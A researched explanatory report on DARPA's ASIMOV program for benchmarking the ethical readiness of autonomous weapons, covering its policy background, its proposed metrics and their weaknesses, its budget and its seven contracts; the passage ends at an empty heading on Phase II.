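# DARPA's ASIMOV program: origins, goals and structure

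## What ASIMOV is, the policy behind it and its name

ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, is a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA pays contractors to develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act ethically in it. The agency invited proposals in January 2024. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* program page, the program does not develop autonomous systems or algorithms for them.

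DARPA is the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. The government founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It has no laboratories of its own. It hires program managers, usually for three to five years, from universities, companies and the armed forces. Each manager argues for an idea, gets a budget and a fixed end date, and pays outside teams to try it, often several at once. Contractors that miss their targets can lose their funding partway through. Another organization, typically one of the armed services, has to take over the projects that survive, because DARPA does not field equipment or write binding standards.

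ASIMOV belongs to DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, which works on how sensors, communications, electronic warfare and weapons combine in combat. The program is intended for military testers, both those who check a system against its specifications during development and those who later try it under realistic conditions.

### The policy DARPA started from

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the call for bids, takes most of its ethical content from existing department policy. DARPA defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel's decisions during operations. It limits the program to doctrine, international humanitarian law, rules of engagement and "ethical standards that can be enumerated". Adherence to the commander's intent, the purpose a commander sets for an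 operation, is a key part of the program. A high score would therefore mean that a weapon had met the military's own standards, which a pacifist or a moral philosopher might not share.

The main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023 with a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone has switched it on. It requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

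That phrase does not require a person to approve every shot, though readers often think it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, corrected a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who had publicly made this mistake. The 2023 revision did not change the position. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

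The directive requires a weapon to go through realistic tests before fielding, which must give "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected against an adversary who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further instructions. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. Some are exempt from this approval, including weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people.

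The directive is less strict than DARPA's description of it. DARPA writes in the solicitation that autonomous weapons must conform to guidelines that "leave no room for error" and gives Directive 3000.09 as the example. The directive only requires minimizing the probability and consequences of failures, which implies that some will happen. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

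One task in the directive closely matches ASIMOV's purpose. The department's research chief, to whom DARPA answers, and its chief AI officer must develop "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the department's AI ethics principles into practice. DARPA published its ASIMOV solicitation exactly a year after the directive took effect. The solicitation does not present the program as a response to that task, so the connection is an inference. It rests on the fact that ASIMOV would supply something the directive calls for but does not contain.

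The principles are older than the 2023 directive. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, argued in a supporting document for its proposed AI principles that a military advantage gained by sacrificing American values would be self-defeating. The secretary of defense adopted five principles in February 2020.

| Principle | What the department commits itself to | Hypothetical example |
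|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | The officer who sends out an armed drone answers for the strike and cannot blame the software |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Developers check whether a recognition program mistakes civilians in local dress for fighters |
| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation | After a wrong strike, investigators can find the software version and training data behind it |
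| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within them | A program that testers have tried only on tanks in open desert does not go to work in a city |
| Governable | Engineers build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to shut a system down | An operator can call off a munition that has begun to follow the wrong vehicle |

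Much of what the principles require applies to people and institutions, so it is hard to assess by testing weapons. DARPA's example for "equitable" is that developers took deliberate steps against bias. An examiner would need the developers' records to check this, because a simulated drone flight could not show whether they did. The boundaries between the principles are also unclear. DARPA lists the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system under "reliable", but the directive puts it under "governable". Anyone who wants to score each principle separately must first decide where such requirements belong.

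In June 2022 the department published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan for applying the principles in training, purchasing, testing and use. DARPA quotes the plan's requirement that the military "demonstrate" that its commitment to lawful and ethical behavior holds at every stage, from design to deployment. This requirement provides a policy basis for a benchmark, because the military needs evidence that others can check.

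### Whether the policy still stands

The 2023 directive appears to be the latest published version as of early December 2026, but a replacement is overdue. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. On June 5, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version and requires a review every year after that. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, described the update as pending in late July, and no new text seems to have become public since.

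It is not yet clear what the revision will change. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June that a hurried rewrite could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. If the department adopted that definition, a benchmark built around single weapons would miss part of what the directive governs.

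The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would write the directive's existing review process into law and define what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, with an initial operating capability due by October 2027.

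The status of the five principles is less clear. On January 9, 2026, the same month as the department's new AI strategy, Hegseth ordered that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association took the order as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, but the department does not seem to have publicly announced that it has withdrawn the principles. The 2023 directive incorporates them in full, so they should continue to apply to weapons as long as the directive's text does.

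The five principles' position looks weaker after the rewrite. Trump's memorandum does not mention them. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to "governable". It has no real counterpart to "equitable"; the nearest is a ban on embedding "ideological bias". If the new directive adopts this vocabulary, ASIMOV's five headings could lose their official basis, though tests of reliability and of the ability to shut a weapon down would still be useful.

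### DARPA's diagnosis and its models

DARPA justifies the program in its solicitation by arguing that people have debated machine ethics since 1942, but have centered on qualitative discussion "rather than measurable quantities that can be independently verified". If a manufacturer claims that its weapon behaves ethically and a critic disagrees, military testers have no agreed way to find out who is right. DARPA wants to give them a common language for settling such questions.

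It is a fair description of the testers' problem but a less convincing explanation of why the debate has stayed qualitative. People also disagree about what the right action would be, and they can't settle that with an instrument.

DARPA has engineering scales in mind as models, such as the Technology Readiness Levels that NASA researchers devised in the 1970s to describe how far a new technology had developed. The usual version now has nine levels. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. By level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in real missions. The scale is crude, but it lets a buyer and a builder who have never met understand each other when one calls a sensor "a level 4".

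Manufacturing Readiness Levels, which DARPA dates to the 1990s, do the same for production, with ten steps from a first look at manufacturing questions to full-rate output. They are the closer model for ASIMOV because assessors grade areas such as design, materials, cost, workforce and quality control separately, so a product can be far along in one and behind in another. DARPA proposes similar graded Autonomy Readiness Levels for each of the five ethical principles.

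One weakness of the comparison is that hard targeting decisions have no agreed end point, and experienced officers and lawyers may differ about them. On the older scales, engineers know what the top level looks like, such as an engine firing in orbit or a factory turning out parts to specification. Readiness levels are also only a ranking. Level 6 is further along than level 3, but nobody can say it is twice as far, so an average of several levels has no clear meaning.

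DARPA also compares the program to the standards behind Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, which had to exist before products using them could spread, and expects quantitative standards to make autonomy more widely accepted in military and civilian life. The benchmark is thus meant to help good systems enter service as well as to keep bad ones out. ASIMOV will not produce a formal standard, which DARPA leaves to possible later programs.

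DARPA also argues in the solicitation that its recent programs "demonstrated higher performance" when the technical approach explicitly included military operational values. This is difficult to check because DARPA does not name the programs there, give figures or explain what it means by performance. Two earlier programs partly fit the description, and DARPA may have meant either, but this is a guess based on their subject matter. Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), from the late 2010s, explored how drones and ground robots could help troops tell hostile people from civilians in a city, with legal and ethical advice from the start. In the Moment, announced in 2022, studies whether algorithms that share the decision-making traits of trusted humans win more trust in situations such as battlefield triage, where experts disagree. It could have had only early results when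 the solicitation came out.

### The name

The program's title spells out the surname of Isaac Asimov, the American science-fiction writer and biochemist. The year 1942 in DARPA's complaint is a citation of Asimov too. That March the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed "Runaround", the story in which the Three Laws of Robotics first appeared in full. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. And it must protect its own existence as long as this conflicts with neither of the others. (Google DeepMind's robot-safety benchmark of the same name has no connection with the program.)

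Asimov is an odd namesake for research on weapons, since his First Law would forbid a robot to attack anyone. His stories also give little reason to hope that a few rules can make machines ethical. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. They gave the order casually, so the Second Law, which requires obedience, has only a weak effect. The robot was expensive, so its makers strengthened the Third Law, which requires it to protect itself, and there is danger near the pool. The robot runs in circles at the distance where the two laws balance, and stops only when one of the men risks his life and brings the First Law into play. Each law works as its makers intended, but the relative weights of the laws cause the problem. A benchmark that combines scores under several principles also needs weights.

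In December 2024, DARPA (2024) described much of Asimov's fiction as an exploration of the edge cases that "break" the intentions of his laws of robotics, often with disastrous results for humans, and presented ASIMOV as an attempt to address the same problem. On that reading, the name suits a testing program better than a rulebook, because testers look for cases in which a rule fails. T. J. Klausutis, the program manager, said of the effort, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

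It is not public who thought of the program or who chose its name. The solicitation lists only a group mailbox as its contact, and the 2024 announcement names Klausutis as the manager but doesn't credit anyone with the idea. The earliest dated record of the program is a guide to handling its sensitive information, which someone at the agency signed on December 14, 2023, six weeks before the solicitation.

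## What the solicitation asked researchers to measure

In its January 2024 solicitation, DARPA asked for benchmarks that measure both the ethical difficulty of a use case and the readiness of an autonomous system to perform in it. A readiness score means little without a difficulty score, because a drone that makes no mistakes over empty desert may still be unfit to fly over a market town. DARPA therefore wanted its contractors, which it calls performers, to build simulations that raise a mission's ethical difficulty step by step and to score the system at each step.

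### What the program leaves out

When DARPA announced the contracts in December 2024, it ruled out autonomous systems, their algorithms, and qualitative benchmarks. In the solicitation, DARPA is slightly less strict and accepts "semi-quantitative" labels, such as "Responsible ARL5", if a performer can show the numbers behind them.

Despite the word "Standards" in the program's name, DARPA left any formal standard to later programs and used the vocabulary of standards only to organize the research. It also did not want a complete set of Autonomy Readiness Levels (ARLs) for the five AI ethics principles. Performers could leave out the levels for everything other than weapons, but they still had to document how many levels each principle has, what each level means, which measurements it needs and how to score it.

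DARPA chose lethal autonomous weapons because it considers them the "highest possible bar" for a benchmark of this kind. DARPA says developers of self-driving cars and large language models have plentiful training data and relatively controlled surroundings, while a weapon must work with little information in a hostile place. Automated decisions in war are also becoming faster and more complex, so DARPA wanted the benchmark to examine every decision up to and including the decision to engage.

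The shortage of data that makes weapons a hard test also leaves researchers with few real cases for checking a benchmark. Success with weapons might not carry over to civilian machines. A hospital robot, for example, raises questions of consent and privacy that hardly come up in target acquisition.

### From the electrical code to a drone

DARPA explains the parts of the scheme by comparing them with the National Electrical Code, the US standard for safe electrical wiring. An electrician wiring a shed picks out only the sections that apply to sheds, looks at the hazards of that particular shed, and chooses a way to deal with them.

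| Term | In the electrical code | In ASIMOV | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The whole code | Outside the program | Readiness levels for every kind of autonomous machine |
| Reference | The sections that apply to a factory | The benchmark for autonomous weapons | A scheme for scoring any such weapon under the five principles |
| Instance | Specific safety aspects of the factory | One scenario | A drone looks for a missile launcher on a farm road |
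| Approach | The procedures that deal with those aspects | One algorithm or system in that scenario | An open-source recognition program with a rule for when to fire |

The farm road example is an air-to-ground target-acquisition Instance, one of the types DARPA invited. The launcher might stand 80 meters from a house, with rain falling and two people in the yard. The Reference first uses facts like these to rate the scene's ethical difficulty. The recognition program then flies the mission in simulation, and the Reference returns a level for each principle, perhaps 5 for "responsible" and 3 for "traceable". Testers can run another program on the same scene and compare the levels, or move the launcher closer to the house and see whether the levels fall.

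### Breaking principles into measurements

Nobody can measure "responsible" directly, so DARPA asked performers to break each principle down in stages. They had to start with the principle's key attributes, then identify the values, actions and behaviors that follow from each attribute, and finally derive observables, which are quantities that software can extract from the scenario or the algorithm. In DARPA's example, "exercise care" is a key attribute of "responsible", and the matching behavior is that operators and systems took appropriate care for the situation.

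DARPA's example ends there. For the farm road, a performer might also ask whether the program checked the list of places it must not strike, estimated the collateral damage before firing, and had another choice. All three come from DARPA's list of possible observables. But DARPA sorts that list by stages of the targeting decision (sensing the target, reading its surroundings and deciding whether to engage) and doesn't connect any entry to a principle. The performers had to make that connection themselves, which could be a lot of work. Diller, Barnes and colleagues ended up with 135 observables for their drone benchmark in *REBAR* (2026).

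Much of the ethical judgment enters at this last step. DARPA's list includes items that software can easily record, such as the weather or the distance to a house, alongside "proportional force used" and "commander's intent", which would each need to be broken down further before anyone could count them. Part of the original idea can also be lost at every stage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem, in which researchers turn an abstract idea into test scenarios and then reduce the scenarios to scores. ASIMOV has more stages. For example, a weapon that checked an outdated no-strike list would pass on that observable but could still hit a recently opened clinic.

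The performers also had to combine the separate measures into an overall assessment, which requires weights. DARPA asked them to discuss the weights in detail but prescribed none. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, show how much the choice of weights can matter. They compared two invented scenarios to find which was better suited to using an autonomous weapon. The first averaged 15 points for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second averaged 8 and 10. One formula derived weights of 0.54 and 0.46 from how much the simulated results varied, and the first scenario scored higher, 9.94 to 8.92. Applied to the same averages, another formula that also used an expert's prior estimates produced weights of 0.07 and 0.93, and the second scenario scored higher, 9.86 to 4.77.

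### Looking inside the algorithm

To score a decision, DARPA wanted to see how the algorithm reached it. Performers had to define "test ports", points where the benchmark could read the algorithm's internal information as well as its output. On the farm road, the output is to fire or to wait. Test ports might add the program's confidence that the object is a launcher, the number of people it has detected and its estimate of the damage. Two programs might both hold fire, one because it detected the people in the yard and the other because it never found the launcher. Evaluators would need the internal information to tell that the second program had been lucky.

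This requires algorithms whose workings testers can inspect. A system is a white box if they can inspect all its workings, a gray box if they can inspect some, and a black box if they can see only its inputs and outputs. In Phase I, the first of two planned 12-month phases, DARPA allowed only open-source or other existing white-box algorithms. In Phase II, it would also accept some that were "sufficiently gray box". DARPA concedes that future weapons may have to be at least gray boxes.

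Manufacturers that treat their software as a trade secret could find that condition hard to accept. It may also be technically difficult to meet, because a neural network that goes straight from camera images to a command may never compute a separate damage estimate that a test port could read.

DARPA wanted test ports partly so that testers could judge ethical performance independently of technical performance. The two are hard to separate in targeting, because the duty to spare civilians depends on recognizing them. DARPA's list of observables lists the accuracy of target identification under engagement reasoning. If an autonomous system mistakes a tractor for a launcher and fires, a tester could reasonably record a technical failure, an ethical one or both.

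The scenes were to be synthetic. Performers had to adapt commercial physics software to simulate cameras, infrared sensors, laser scanners and radar, so that they could run enough variations for reliable statistics. DARPA accepted that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce real sensors, but it was interested in how a weapon reasons through an engagement. In Phase II the government planned to collect field data to calibrate the simulations. Researchers can use such data to check whether a simulated truck looks like a real one on radar, but not whether the benchmark was right to give a strike on that truck a low score.

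DARPA suggests ways to make the scenes more difficult, including larger forces, weaker communications, changed rules of engagement and enemy deception. For Phase II it adds perfidy, the war crime of abusing legal protection to attack, for example by faking a surrender. Some of these are ethical difficulties in themselves, while others make the mission harder and matter ethically only in certain cases. For example, a lost radio link raises an ethical problem if the drone needed to ask a commander about the people in the yard, but hardly matters ethically if the drone is flying home.

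DARPA also proposes a longer-term idea, an ethical version of the confusion matrix. Engineers use an ordinary confusion matrix to sort a classifier's answers into hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. DARPA writes that similar methods "may one day" serve to assess ethical performance, but it does not define the four ethical outcomes. One possible version looks like this:

| | Firing would be right | Firing would be wrong |
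|---|---|---|
| The weapon fires | True positive: it hits an isolated launcher | False positive: it hits the launcher as a family walks past |
| The weapon holds fire | False negative: the isolated launcher escapes and shells a town | True negative: it waits until the family has gone |

Someone has to decide in advance how to classify each case. This is easy for trucks and tanks, because the engineers know which vehicles they parked in the field. It is harder for a strike on a launcher when a family is walking past. If the launcher were seconds away from firing at a city, some military lawyers might call the strike proportionate and put it in the other category.

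### Three metrics for a benchmark

DARPA set three metrics for judging the performers' benchmarks, and made continued funding depend on satisfactory progress. Performers could propose others of their own.

| Metric | DARPA's example | Phase I target | Phase II target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 800 of 1,000 Instances measured = 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | 30 of 50 similar Instances with the same scores = 60% | 68% | 95% |
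| Compactness | 100 inputs reduced to 40 = 2.5 | None | Not yet set |

Coverage is the share of cases that a Reference can measure. The military users were to decide which conditions the Reference should cover, and DARPA expected more than 100 conditions. In the worked example, a Reference that measures 800 of 1,000 Instances just meets the Phase I target. But DARPA defines an accurate measurement as one made "correctly, or without outputting an error", and these are very different standards, since a bathroom scale could show everyone the wrong weight without outputting an error.

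Repeatability has a similar ambiguity. DARPA's table of metrics defines it as the share of trials in which the benchmark returns "the correct level", but the worked example counts only how often the scores agree. By that count, a benchmark that always returned the same wrong score would get 100%. In the example, testers run 50 similar Instances with small changes, such as a missing test port or a switch from infrared to radar, and 30 get the same scores. That is 60%, which would miss the first target of 68%.

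The targets are stricter than they look if a match means that the levels for all five principles agree. If the five levels varied independently, each would have to stay the same in about 93% of trials for all five to match in 68%, and in about 99% for all five to match in 95%. DARPA does not explain why it chose 68% and 95%. They may come from the normal distribution, where roughly those percentages of values lie within one and two standard deviations of the mean.

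A benchmark can also be too repeatable. If the launcher moves ten meters and the house is then inside the blast radius, the score should change. Even DARPA's example of a missing test port is debatable, since a program whose reasoning is less visible is arguably less traceable. Testers need to know which changes are ethically trivial before they can treat a changed score as a flaw in the benchmark.

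Compactness measures how far a benchmark's inputs can be reduced, since one with fewer inputs would take less work to use. A Reference that needs 100 inputs in full and 40 in its reduced form has a Compactness of 100/40, or 2.5. DARPA left the target to be worked out with military testers.

The smaller version must keep 90% of the Coverage from Phase I, which is hard to reconcile with the Phase II target of 95% Coverage. A performer that had just met the Phase I target of 80% would need only 72%, and even one with a perfect Phase I result would need only 90%. DARPA's worked example allows another reading, because it gives the requirement simply as "90% Coverage". Perhaps the full Reference had to reach 95% and the compact one could fall below it, but DARPA doesn't say so.

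Performers could also cut inputs that are rarely needed but important. If an input for detecting surrender is needed in only 2% of Instances, a performer could drop it and stay well within the permitted loss of Coverage, even though those Instances may matter most. DARPA asks for an "impact factor" for each observable, which could keep such inputs from being cut if it reflected how serious an error would be as well as how often the input is needed.

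### Whether the metrics test ethics

A benchmark can be broad, stable and small and still be invalid. A Reference that gave every weapon level 5 on every principle in every scenario would never output an error, so its Coverage would be 100% on the looser definition. It would always agree with itself, so its Repeatability would be 100% by the calculation in DARPA's example. And because it would ignore its inputs, a performer could remove nearly all of them. Only the words "correctly" and "correct level" would disqualify it, and testers need to know the right answer to apply those words.

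Specialists in measurement call the missing quality construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. DARPA's metrics deal with parts of this. Coverage resembles content validity, meaning that a test includes all the important aspects of its subject. Repeatability resembles reliability, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can give exactly the same score each time and still miss much of what it is meant to measure. The gap in DARPA's design is common, as only 53.4% of the 445 papers on language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence of construct validity.

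DARPA lists "ground truth", the engineers' term for known right answers, as part of a performer's proposed benchmark, along with the test data and the observables, but never defines it. A simulator can supply physical facts, such as where the civilians were and whether the launcher was real, but not the judgment that a strike was disproportionate. If the performers supply those judgments themselves, "correct" will mean little more than that the software agrees with the people who built it.

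The government's verification team was to evaluate the benchmarks independently, which would catch some of this. For example, it could prepare Instances that the performers had not seen and record the expected answers beforehand. But DARPA asked the team to score Coverage, Repeatability and Compactness, and did not explain how to establish the right ethical answer.

The ELSI group, which advises the program on ethical, legal and societal implications, is the closest thing to an outside check on ethics. DARPA planned to consider the group's views on the ethics of the synthetic scenes and have it review the algorithms' performance in each round of tests "from a human vantage point". These reviews could have provided evidence of the benchmark's validity if the advisers had judged recorded missions without seeing the benchmark's scores, and the verification team had then compared their judgments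 with the scores. The team would first have needed to check whether the advisers agreed with one another, because a score can't match all their judgments if they disagree. But DARPA's metrics include no such comparison, and a performer could meet every numerical target even if the advisers objected to its results.

Human review would still fall short of ground truth. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, a DARPA-funded project on testing the ethics of autonomous systems, accept that subjective ethical judgments have no ground-truth values. Their method asks an evaluator which of two outcomes is better and builds a model of the evaluator's preferences from the answers. Panels of officers and lawyers could probably compare two outcomes more easily than they could score a single strike. In most of the experiments, however, the evaluator was a language model following criteria that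 the researchers had written into its instructions. The results show that the method can find scenarios that fit a given set of preferences, but Parashar and colleagues take no position on whether those preferences are the right ones.

Some checks would not require anyone to settle moral questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how AI models rank on different benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same ability should produce more similar rankings than benchmarks of different abilities, but the study found no such difference for tests of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning. ASIMOV's testers could similarly compare a weapon's ethics scores with its accuracy at recognizing targets. If the two always rose and fell together, the benchmark would probably be measuring recognition rather than ethics. Testers could also check whether the five principles produce different rankings,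 since a single score might be enough if they did not.

Rebecca Crootof, a University of Richmond professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics, though she was not claiming that the agency thinks one can. Low Coverage or Repeatability would be evidence that a particular benchmark had failed as a measuring tool. High scores on all three metrics would not answer Crootof's question, because a benchmark could score well without measuring ethics at all.

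## Timetable, management, budget and contracts

DARPA took just over a year to get from its first dated document on ASIMOV to a public list of contractors.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 14, 2023 | An official signs the guide to handling the program's sensitive information |
| January 25, 2024 | DARPA posts the solicitation |
| January 29 | Industry day in Arlington, Virginia |
| February 12 | Deadline for abstracts |
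| March 28 | Deadline for full proposals |
| October (unconfirmed) | CoVar, a Virginia company, receives its contract |
| December 19 | DARPA names seven performers |

Bidders had little time at the start. Registration for the industry day, where they could pitch themselves to possible partners in 60-second talks and meet the program manager one to one, closed on January 22, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers brief industry on ethics of military artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). DARPA posted the solicitation three days later. Everyone who wanted to compete had to submit an abstract, a short outline of the proposal, by February 12. A team that first heard of ASIMOV through the solicitation had 18 days to find partners and write an abstract. DARPA updated its notice on February 9, three days before the deadline, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA updates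 ASIMOV program*.

A timetable like this favors organizations that already watch for DARPA's notices, but some philosophers still applied. The New Republic spoke to one from a rejected team and to another applicant, Jeremy Davis of the University of Georgia.

DARPA told bidders it would give the most weight to scientific and technical merit, then to relevance to its mission, then to a realistic cost and schedule. It warned them not to offer low-risk ideas and junior staff just to keep the price down. Foreign organizations could bid if they complied with US export controls and security rules, so an Australian university could compete.

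### Two phases of 12 months

Phase I tests whether the idea is feasible. Within six months of signing, each performer had to present its breakdown of the five principles, a first set of scenarios and a working simulator. By month 11 it had to give DARPA a requirements document, its test results and a final report. The performers chose their own first scenarios, although the government's verification team and the ethics advisers could add others.

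At the end of Phase I, DARPA planned to select from the competing benchmarks to make one "intermediate ASIMOV Reference", and said it might drop performers or narrow their work as a result. Under this wording, DARPA seems free to take one performer's treatment of "traceable" and another's of "reliable". Combining them could be awkward because each performer decides how many readiness levels a principle has, so a score of 5 could be near the top of a six-level scale or in the middle of a nine-level one.

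Phase II is an option that bidders had to price in their original proposals but the government did not have to buy. It would add harder scenarios, including orders that create dilemmas under the laws of war, and possibly field data. The program was to have performance thresholds for the lower readiness levels by the end of Phase I, and Phase II would add those for the higher levels.

Because the main Phase I results were due by month 11, DARPA had about a month to compare the benchmarks and decide on the option if it wanted to avoid a gap. The plan also calls for simulated radar data within the first six months of Phase I, but then calls for performers to integrate radar in Phase II as if it were new. Perhaps DARPA expected only a basic version at first.

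### Who runs the program and who checks it

T. J. Klausutis was the program manager when DARPA announced the awards. He may have run ASIMOV from the beginning, but this is unconfirmed, and the industry day notice mentions a program manager without naming one. The dates would fit, since he joined the Strategic Technology Office in August 2022, 17 months before the solicitation, according to DARPA's *Timothy Klausutis* page. A normal term would end between August 2025 and August 2027, so someone else may have taken over since.

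Klausutis, an electrical engineer, came from the Munitions Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory, where he led research on seekers, the sensors that guide a weapon to its target. His listed interests include autonomous weapons that work together over a network. He therefore knows the technology ASIMOV is meant to test and comes from the part of the military that develops it.

The same directorate, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, awarded CoVar's contract on DARPA's behalf. DARPA often has other military offices sign and administer contracts while it directs the research. The laboratory's role in the other six awards is unclear.

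Three outside bodies surround the performers:

| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Verification team | DARPA, government testers, simulation specialists and the armed services | Supplies scenarios, organizes field data collection and scores the benchmarks |
| ELSI group | People with "diverse expertise", under a separate contractor | Advises on ethical, legal and societal implications |
| Technical community panel | Engineers from the open-source community | Tries out interim versions and comments on simulations and algorithms |

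The verification team is independent of the performers but not of DARPA, which has its own people on it. DARPA also expected much of the team to sit on the technical panel, so the two would not be fully separate checks. The panel was to receive each performer's benchmark at least twice a year and be invited to at least one program event a year.

DARPA said it would "review input" from the ELSI group, so the group can advise but cannot block a scenario or reject a benchmark. DARPA also said it did not intend to set up a formal federal advisory committee for ASIMOV. Such committees generally have to hold open meetings and keep public records. Without one, outsiders may find it hard to learn what the advisers said or whether anyone acted on it. When DARPA announced the awards, it described a "robust advisory group of diverse stakeholders" without naming its members.

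### Budget requests

DARPA asked Congress for $5 million for ASIMOV in fiscal 2024 and $22 million in fiscal 2025, according to Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year*. The 2025 request was larger than the $13.8 million DARPA wanted that year for REMA, a program to make off-the-shelf drones autonomous, and about half the nearly $41 million it wanted for a program on AI pilots.

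The $5 million was a budget request, although The New Republic wrote that DARPA had "allotted" it. Congress can approve a different amount, and the agency can later shift some money between programs. Spending in a given year also doesn't have to match the request for that year. Fiscal 2024 ended on September 30, 2024, before CoVar's apparent contract date, but the Pentagon usually has two years to commit research money.

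ASIMOV's funding is harder to trace from fiscal 2026, because DARPA reorganized its budget. The program had been part of a budget line called Network-Centric Warfare Technology. HigherGov's *Network-Centric Warfare Technology*, a page from a company that compiles government spending data, shows that line falling from $866.5 million in fiscal 2025 to nothing in the next request. DARPA had moved the work to a new line, DARPA Advanced Technology Development, for which it requested about $1.73 billion.

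Within the new line, the Advanced Systems project accounts for $445.3 million. Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* lists benchmarks and "autonomy readiness levels" for autonomous systems among the areas in the new line where companies might find work. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* includes ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems in its summary of Advanced Systems. Both descriptions closely match ASIMOV, but neither gives the program's share of the money. That share must be small, because the project also pays for submarine propulsion and missile defense.

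### The seven contracts

DARPA named seven performers in December 2024 but did not give the value of any contract. Figures for two of the seven come from other announcements.

| Performer | What it is | Contract value |
|---|---|---|
| CoVar | AI company in McLean, Virginia | $8 million |
| Kitware | Employee-owned software company in New York State | $3.9 million |
| Lockheed Martin | Arms maker | No figure from DARPA |
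| RTX Technology Research Center | Research arm of RTX, the arms maker formerly called Raytheon | No figure from DARPA |
| SAAB, Inc. | US arm of Saab, the Swedish arms maker | No figure from DARPA |
| Systems & Technology Research | Defense research company | No figure from DARPA |
| University of New South Wales (UNSW) | Australian public university | No figure from DARPA |

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* reported COVAR's $8 million award, and Kitware (2024) announced its own. The two awards total $11.9 million, excluding any payments to the other five performers, the advisers or the verification team. They are a poor basis for estimating the cost of the whole program because it is unclear whether either sum includes the Phase II option.

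Some contracts fund more than one organization. Kitware leads a team with six partners, including the University of Pennsylvania, the simulation company Duality AI and Charles River Analytics. Kitware had worked on DARPA's earlier URSA and In the Moment programs.

Deane-Peter Baker, a professor in the School of Humanities and Social Sciences at UNSW Canberra, leads UNSW's project, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". According to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, the team also draws on UNSW's law faculty and on engineers, psychologists and life scientists at Arizona State. UNSW (2025) called the award a "multi-year contract", which probably counts the option as well, since Phase I lasts only 12 months.

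DARPA wrote on the first page of the solicitation that it anticipated multiple awards, and its plan to choose among benchmarks after Phase I only makes sense with several performers. The New Republic, however, reported that DARPA had split the contract into "small, partial awards", and took this as a sign that the agency's leaders might also consider the research a dead end. The split would be better evidence of doubt if DARPA had accepted only parts of the winning proposals, as "partial" may imply, but the magazine does not explain what was cut.

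DARPA is open about its doubts. Klausutis called the effort "wildly aspirational" and said that it might not achieve all its goals. Falling short is fairly normal for the agency, and one former director estimated that 85 to 90 percent of its projects fail, according to The New Republic.

### Whether Phase II went ahead

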